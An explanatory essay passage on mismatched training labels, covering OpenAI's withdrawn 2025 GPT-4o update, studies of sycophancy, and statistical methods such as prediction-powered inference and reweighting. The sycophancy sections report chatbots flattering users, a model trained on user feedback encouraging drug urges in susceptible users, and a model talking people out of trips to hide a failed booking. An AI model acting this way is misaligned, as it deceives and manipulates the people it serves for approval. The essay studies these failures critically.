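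In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so it is less certain that the formula needs a square root than that the gain grows slowly. As in Gao's study, a large reward model supplied the labels and also defined the true reward. A developer who uses GPT-4's labels to build a chatbot for people lacks that advantage, because extra labels would bring the chatbot closer to what GPT-4 prefers but would not remove any difference between GPT-4's preferences and those of users.

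## The GPT-4o update trained on users' own ratings

A developer can collect labels from a chatbot's users by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, using a new reward based on such ratings. The labels now came from the model's own users, but the update made GPT-4o so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

This fault is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need to hear something else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

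### The launch and the withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded from early use that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before launch, the model did well on fixed sets of questions, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with other users'. The users who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

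The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one largely measured the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to get. Although a trial with real users can reveal a population error, it can't reveal a flaw in the label it uses to measure success.

### How much of the fault lay with the ratings

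In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, published on 2 May, it was more cautious and described the thumbs reward as one of several changes, alongside better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem when they were combined. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not explain in this account what the fresher data did.

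Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward 20%, the honest answer still scores higher overall, because its weighted advantage is 0.8 points against the flattering answer's 0.6. Now suppose another change cuts the honest answer's advantage on the main reward to 0.7 points. Without the thumbs reward, the honest answer would still score higher. With it, the flattering answer does, by 0.6 to 0.56. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers a model already gives.

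OpenAI published no figures, so readers cannot tell from its accounts how much the ratings contributed. A live experiment at Meta comes closer to measuring the effect of user feedback, because it varied only the weight on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart. They combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a Llama model, then tested each on at least a million user prompts.

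| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model said goodbye more often because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. For every 10,000 messages, it received about three more hearts than the baseline and said "bye" about 200 more times.

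The helpfulness score comes from a model of paid annotators' choices, which Han and colleagues consider an imperfect guide to what users want. Some of the 16% drop could therefore reflect a difference in taste. But the reward model for hearts was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, which is harder to excuse. (The paper's introduction says that the gain of up to 28% came while maintaining helpfulness, which does not fit its results.)

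### Approval now and benefit later

If every user rated every answer, the population term would be zero. The proxy term would remain, because people rate their immediate reaction to an answer, not whether it leaves them better off. Similarly, repayment does not show whether a loan helped the borrower.

Users can give high ratings to conversations that may not serve their interests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The classifier looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. These conversations got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

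In conversations with signs of actual harm, the share of positive ratings was well below average when users had sent messages Claude drafted for them, for example to a partner, and then expressed regret. It was above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, since most of them still held those beliefs. A rating can therefore reflect a harm only if the user has noticed it by the time they give the rating.

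This evidence is observational. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. Someone in a crisis may also be grateful for any help. Severe cases were rare, and fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations carried a serious risk of distorted beliefs.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, compared three sets of human choices. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The middle column below leaves out ties. The last column covers mistaken claims about morals or relationships. It gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

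| Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred, all claims | Margin on mistaken moral claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 59% | +23.4 |
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 59% | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment's raters in five countries | 52% | −2.3 |

Users and crowd workers liked agreement equally often overall, but users liked undeserved agreement far more than crowd workers did. This fits OpenAI's explanation, though the three groups also saw different conversations and answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task matters too, because Chatbot Arena's voters may just pick what they enjoy.

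People do not always prefer a more flattering chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make choices about matters such as investing and sharing money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. Participants found a version made more sycophantic slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

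The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the participant was already leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people leaning in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations were supportive, and the effect almost disappeared. Some sycophancy may therefore do little harm when an answer still contains useful information. But these were economic decisions, and OpenAI's update caused most concern in personal conversations.

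### Who rates answers

Conlon and Schwardmann asked every participant for a rating after each conversation, but few users of a real product give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At Meta, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and these clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. OpenAI has not given a figure for the ratings behind its update.

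Less is known about who rates answers. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about feedback (*Constraining Participation*, 2024). Of these users, 63% were men and more than three quarters were under 35. The researchers recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts, so the imbalance may reflect how they recruited rather than who rates answers.

User ratings are therefore selective labels, because users choose which answers to rate. Reweighting can correct for some subjects being rated more often than others, but not for users' opinions of an answer affecting whether they rate it. If 60% of users like an answer, but those who dislike it are twice as likely to rate it, only 43% of its ratings will be positive. The labels come from the deployment population, but only from a small part of it that may not be typical.

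### Treating susceptible users differently

Ratings from users carry a risk that ratings from paid workers mostly avoid, because a user's messages give the model a good deal of information about the person who will rate its answer. The model usually has no information about a paid rater.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does with this information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model produced the answers for the next round.

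In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few "gameable" ones rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others sound advice. Encouraging everyone would have pleased 2% of users and displeased the rest, but the model could get approval from both groups by using cues about each user's character.

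This behaviour does not show up in average results. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. It would probably have beaten the original in an A/B test based on ratings, since the users it harmed were also satisfied.

The remedies worked only partly. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But when the chatbot's booking tool had failed, a model that would otherwise have learned to say that the booking had succeeded learned instead to talk people out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

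Williams and colleagues designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are or how strongly they would affect a large commercial model also trained on other rewards.

### OpenAI's new checks and the 2026 measurements

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even minor updates. In its first account, it said it would change how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

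The sycophancy tests address the most obvious gap, because they do not depend on whether users are pleased. Training for long-term satisfaction is harder. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much more difficult to predict from its answers than heart reactions are. People may also keep using a product that does them no good.

Sycophancy still appears in later measurements. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were together more sycophantic than 73.5% of the others.

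Bhattacharjee and colleagues found much larger differences between models when they used messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Across 14 models, the share of answers that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing a user's claim as a question instead of an assertion also changes measured sycophancy substantially.

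Removing user ratings from training would probably not eliminate sycophancy either. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2 points during preference training and by 12 points in a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. These models learned from published datasets and not from a product's live ratings, so the study does not rule out that OpenAI's thumbs reward made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

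None of this shows whether OpenAI's new checks work. The studies did not test the withdrawn version, and a flat trend across 17 companies is weak evidence about one company's release process. The company could provide better evidence by publishing scores on the same sycophancy test for the withdrawn version, the version before it and OpenAI's current models.

Another of OpenAI's remedies could make the problem worse. It promised more personalization, including a choice of personalities, in addition to the existing option to give ChatGPT custom instructions. In the Meta study, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points and a range of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the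 profile and the user's message. The profiles were synthetic and more detailed than many users would write, but custom instructions in which people describe themselves could have a similar effect.

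## How to detect and correct mismatched labels

To find both kinds of label error, a developer needs people from the deployment population and a better measure of the target than the training label. OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update included people from that population but lacked a better measure.

### A random sample with the target measured

The most direct check is to pick people at random from those the model will score and record the best available measure of the target for each. A lender would approve a few hundred applicants regardless of their scores, as Monedo did, and wait for the loans to end. Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) would measure the full income of a few hundred registered households.

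To estimate a rate p to within a margin e with 95% confidence, the sample needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

cases. For a default rate of about 20% and a margin of 4 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0016, or about 384. The size of the population hardly matters, so a lender with a million applicants needs no more cases than one with 20,000. Halving the margin to 2 points takes four times as many cases, about 1,537. And 384 cases are enough only for a single overall rate. If a tenth of applicants are market traders, the sample will include about 38 of them, and the margin for traders will be about 13 points. A lender worried about traders should sample 384 of them separately.

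If the lender also records the old label, it can measure each error term. In the earlier example of self-employed applicants under 30, the model predicted 10%, but 14% would miss the first payment and 20% would default. With a sample of 400 such applicants, the margin of error on the 14% is 3.4 points, only just small enough to distinguish the population term of −4 points from zero.

Retraining on such a sample can reduce both terms. A few hundred cases are often too few to train a model from scratch but may be enough to adapt an existing one, as when the cervical screening researchers added photographs of 350 women taken with a new phone. The sample also has to stay random. If a lender loses touch with a third of the borrowers, or a clinic with the patients who felt well, the labels are selective again.

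A cheaper check, which requires no labels, is to compare the model's inputs before and after deployment. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports on a tumour classifier used at two new sites. The images at both sites differed greatly from the original ones, but the classifier became much less accurate at only one. A conditional shift can also make a model less accurate while leaving the inputs looking the same. A change in inputs is a good reason to collect labels, but comparing inputs can't replace collecting them.

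### Adding cheap labels to a small sample

A lender can easily generate predictions for thousands of applicants but may have real outcomes for only a few hundred. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine the two. Suppose a model predicts an average default rate of 12% across 10,000 applicants. For another 400 applicants, drawn at random from the same pool, it predicts an average of 13%, but 20% of them default. The model's predictions are 7 points too low on average, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 7 = 19%.

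The 400 outcomes alone would have given 20%. The combined estimate is a point lower because the model rated the 400 as slightly riskier than the 10,000, probably by chance. Its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (prediction − outcome) / 400 + variance of predictions / 10,000)

The first part matters most, so the gain depends on how well the predictions track individual outcomes. If the model explains a quarter of the variation in default and its predictions are too low by the same amount for everyone, the margin is 3.4 points, compared with 3.9 from the 400 outcomes alone. For a margin of 4 points, the lender would need about 290 real outcomes instead of 384, a modest but worthwhile saving. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such samples and warns that people who count predictions as real outcomes will choose samples that are too small. Counting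 the 10,000 predictions as real outcomes here would give a default rate of 12%, give or take 0.6 points, which is wrong by 7 points.

The method works with predictions from any source, including synthetic labels written by a language model. Their average error does not bias the estimate, because the method measures that error on the random sample and subtracts it. Bad labels can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers contain a mistake, and an AI grader flags 70% of the faulty answers and 20% of the sound ones. The table applies a variance formula from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) to this case.

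| Labels used to estimate the 20% rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| 400 human labels | 3.9 |
| 400 human and 10,000 AI labels, original method | 4.6 |
| 400 human and 10,000 AI labels, PPI++ | 3.5 |

With the original method, using this grader is worse than using no grader. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the grader's labels a weight, usually between 0 and 1, that depends on how informative they are. Here the best weight is about 0.37.

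This makes synthetic labels safe for measurement, but only when the cases are real. The method would not have worked with the invented patients used to train Watson for Oncology, because no hospital's patients were a random draw from the same source. The human labels also have to come from the deployment population and measure the target. If the 400 loans were all ones the lender had approved, the corrected estimate would describe only approved borrowers.

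Nor does the correction repair the model. Adding 7 points to every applicant's predicted risk would fix the average but not the ranking.

### Reweighting old cases

Reweighting adjusts old data to resemble the deployment population without collecting new labels. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 loans, 10% of them to self-employed people, and half of its new applicants are self-employed. In the old data, 20% of the self-employed and 8% of everyone else defaulted, an average of 9.2%. The lender gives each self-employed borrower a weight of 5 and every other borrower a weight of 5/9, which raises the average to 14%. This estimate is correct for the new applicants if each group still defaults at its old rate.

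The result now depends heavily on 100 loans, so its margin of error is 4.0 points. It would have been 2.2 points with a thousand loans to the new mix of applicants.

Now suppose the new self-employed applicants default at 30%, perhaps because a recession has hit small traders. The true average is then 19%, but reweighting still gives 14%, because it changes how much each old loan counts and leaves the repayment record the same. So it reduces neither term of the label specification error, since both compare outcomes among people with the same features. It can improve the estimated average and the model's fit for types of people who were rare in the old data. If the lender had never lent to a self-employed person, reweighting could do neither, because there would be no loans to give extra weight.

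An analyst has to know why the inputs changed before choosing whether to reweight or use another method, and the inputs alone do not show the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a model that uses customers' recorded activity to predict which of them will leave. Recorded activity might fall because the firm has attracted different customers, because its customers have changed their behaviour, or because a database fault has lost some records. Reweighting estimated the model's performance accurately when the customers were different, but its error was much larger when records were missing or several causes were mixed. Another method, which alters the recorded activity and keeps the outcomes, worked for missing records but did badly when behaviour had changed.

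Some labels from the deployment population make it possible to detect conditional shift, a change in how labels relate to features. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) first train a second model to predict from features alone whether a person comes from the training or the deployment population. The people this model cannot tell apart form a shared group, on which they compare the original model's error in the two populations. They attribute any difference in that group to conditional shift, and the rest of the lost accuracy to a larger share of familiar but hard-to-predict people or to people who were rare or absent in training.

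They tried this on US census data, with a model that predicts whether someone has a job. The table shows the model's accuracy on the target population before and after they applied the remedy based on the diagnosis.

| Fault in the training data | Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Reweight | 69% | 80% |
| Nobody over 25 | Collect data on all ages | 66% | 73% |
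| From West Virginia, used in Maryland, with education left out | Add education | 61% | 70% |

The researchers had created these faults themselves, so the results show that the diagnosis can work but not how often it would in practice. The third remedy added education to the model's inputs. Employment had differed between Marylanders and West Virginians with the same inputs, partly because Marylanders are better educated. Adding education turned much of this conditional shift into a covariate shift, which made the old labels from West Virginia useful again.

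A model's average performance can hide a decline that affects only a few people. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore searches for subgroups in which covariate or conditional shift has made the model perform much worse. A domain expert first sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop in performance worth detecting.

### Which kind of shift is more common

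If most real shifts were covariate shifts, reweighting would be enough for many lenders and hospitals. The best evidence suggests that they are not. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 22 algorithms on five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and split the lost accuracy with Cai and colleagues' method. In 169 pairs of places or periods, accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Conditional shift caused more than half of the loss in 87.2% of those pairs. (The paper's introduction gives the share as 80%.)

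In one pair that crossed from a rich country to an emerging market, models trained on New York taxi rides to predict which trips would last at least half an hour lost 16.1 points in Bogotá. All of that loss came from conditional shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Models trained on 2010 data to predict who had public health insurance in New York lost 6.4 points on 2017 data, and conditional shift accounted for only 13% of that loss. A lender that reuses a scorecard in the same city a few years later may therefore face a different problem from one that takes it abroad.

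Methods designed to cope with shift, including several kinds of reweighting, did not clearly beat an ordinary model. A later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reached the same conclusion from 60,000 configurations. Adding small amounts of relevant data helped more. A model predicting who earns over $50,000 lost about 10 points of accuracy when it was applied to Puerto Rico instead of California. The researchers suspected that language was involved, so they added answers to a census question on how well people speak English, which cut the loss to about 2 points. The same addition made no significant difference for South Dakota. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Ricans to the training data also helped, especially when they came from the group with the largest conditional shift, mainly graduates in professional jobs.

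These datasets contain no loans or patients, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The explanation probably will, because most tables lack important facts about people. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, which covers 7,650 shifts between places, adds that when such facts are missing, the original data may reveal little about the new population. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* offers 15 tasks in fields including finance and health care, and splitting the losses on those tasks would be a good test of whether the pattern holds there.

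### Correcting the proxy

If new labels from the right people record the same proxy as the old ones, they reduce only the error caused by the difference in population. For example, if a lender uses missed first payments as a proxy for default, and 14% of new applicants miss the first payment while 20% default, 400 records from those applicants would give an estimate near 14%, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. With 40,000 records, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be about 6 points below the default rate.

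One way to find a proxy error is to train models on several candidate labels and compare whom they select, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and chronic conditions. If two labels give different results for a group, at least one is wrong for that group, and a small sample with a better measure of the target can show which. Labels that give the same result may still share an error. For example, cost and diagnoses both depend on seeing a doctor, so both will understate the needs of people who cannot get an appointment.

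In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues recommend writing down how the target produces the proxy separately from how the features predict it, so that others can check each assumption. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use such a model to correct yes-or-no labels. Let α be the share of people without a condition whose records wrongly show it, and β the share of people with it whose records miss it. If η∗ is the true risk for people with certain features and η is the rate in their records, then

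η = (1 − β)η∗ + α(1 − η∗), and so η∗ = (η − α) / (1 − α − β)

If α is 10% and β is 30%, a recorded rate of 22% means a true risk of 20%, and a recorded rate of 40% means a true risk of 50%.

α and β are hard to find without observing the target. Guerdan and colleagues use "anchors", groups whose true risk is known from another source. If a very accurate test shows that some patients don't have the disease, but 10% of them have the diagnosis on record, α is 10%. If biopsies confirm the disease in other patients, and 70% of them have the diagnosis on record, β is 30%. The overall prevalence from a separate survey can replace either group.

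They tested the correction on simulated data in which the true outcomes were known. The table gives accuracy after training on 60,000 cases.

| α and β | Proxy, uncorrected | Corrected, α and β estimated | Corrected, α and β known | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 40% | 51.4% | 69.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| 20% and 20% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| 40% and 0% | 61.9% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 76.9% |

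Averaged over different error rates, the uncorrected model stopped improving by 50,000 cases. But when cases and non-cases were mislabeled at the same rate, using the proxy uncorrected worked better than correcting it. Such errors pull every estimate toward 50% but never across it, so they don't change a yes-or-no decision made at 50%. When records miss 40% of true cases and contain no false ones, someone with an 80% risk appears to have a 48% risk and falls below that cutoff.

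The correction assumes that the error rates α and β are the same for everyone who received the same treatment. It would not have fixed the care-management software. When patients share the same error rates, a higher recorded rate always means a higher true risk, so the correction changes their estimates but not their order. The software went wrong because cost understated need more for Black patients than for White ones, and correcting that requires separate error rates for each group.

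Treatment can also change a proxy label's error rates. Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed the use of cost as a proxy for medical need. Among patients without high need, cost wrongly indicated high need in 37% overall, but in 64% of those enrolled in the care programme. Among patients with high need, it missed 38% overall and 13% of those enrolled. Closer supervision probably led to more spending on the enrolled patients. A hospital that retrains a model on records from its own programme could therefore mistake spending caused by the programme for evidence of medical need.

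If no trustworthy anchor exists, an organization has to record the outcome that matters, such as whether a loan was eventually repaid, whether a patient recovered, or how an employee performed after a year. This is slow and expensive, but the organization can follow up just a few hundred people chosen at random, use the proxy for everyone else, and combine the two with prediction-powered inference.

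### When to repair a model and when not to use one

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that repair is often the wrong goal. They object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base decisions about that person on the prediction. They drew on 387 reports, articles and web pages to choose eight systems for close study, including the cost-based care software and systems from the lender Upstart and the hiring company HireVue.

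Wang and colleagues list seven flaws in systems that use predictions to make decisions about people, including the two kinds of label error. Their example of population error is a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, used in some places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data. The cutoffs were badly wrong there, and courts detained too many people. The other five flaws are that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, that people's lives are hard to predict, that technical fixes do not make unequal accuracy fair, that a proper appeals process uses up the promised savings, and that people game the score. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them.

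The argument doesn't cover some of the cases in this field. Kenya's premium formula estimates what a household spends now, and Watson for Oncology copied doctors' choices. Neither fits the definition, because neither predicts a future outcome, but both have the same label errors as the cases that do fit.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, replied to a book by two of the paper's authors in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*. He argues that predictive AI should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, who are inconsistent and have biases that are hard to trace. Researchers found the fault in the care software and largely corrected it by changing the label, which nobody can do with a doctor's intuition. Fixed rules, such as Kenya's old flat premium, also make mistakes.

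Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and that officials seldom test their rules. But they point out that officials could test them, and that simple formulas worked out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

Inzlicht also cites decades of research in which algorithms outperformed people, but the proxy problem weakens some of that evidence. Guerdan and colleagues point out that such comparisons usually score both on the recorded label, although people are often trying to judge the target. A doctor who picks the sickest patients will score poorly if the label is cost. Scoring doctors on the target does not always make them look better, though. In the care programme, they enrolled barely more Black patients than a random draw would have.

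A fair comparison would run the model, the current practice and a simple rule on the same random sample, and measure the target for everyone in it. It makes sense to ask developers and their customers to pay for this, as Wang and colleagues would, because they hold the data and outsiders often cannot get it. But the alternative to the model should have to pass the same test, which it would not have to do under a presumption against models alone. If nobody can measure the target even for a few hundred people, nobody can tell whether a repair has worked, and the case for using the model is weak.

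Expanding a programme is sometimes a better investment than improving the model that selects people for it. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out when each is the better choice. Suppose a hospital programme has 50 places and the model fills 30 of them with patients who need it. A better model might raise that to 35. Adding 50 places would reach 15 more patients who need the programme, even if only 30% of the new places went to such patients, so the choice depends on what each option costs. Predictions about individuals may also be unnecessary. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes earlier work that used a simple mathematical model of aid. In that model, selecting individuals worked better than selecting whole groups only when inequality between groups was low and the budget was high. Where poverty is concentrated in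 a few districts, a government can do well by helping everyone in them.

Institutions can also use a model for only part of a decision. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found that human judgment added substantial predictive value even when several models agreed, which is a reason not to leave the easy-looking cases to software. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses lotteries among people who have passed an initial screening. Inzlicht objects to deciding parole by chance, but concedes that a lottery can make sense where prediction is poor. A lender could approve the safest applicants, refuse the riskiest and draw lots among those in between. Because the winners would be chosen at random, their repayment records would give the lender representative labels for the applicants it finds hardest to judge.
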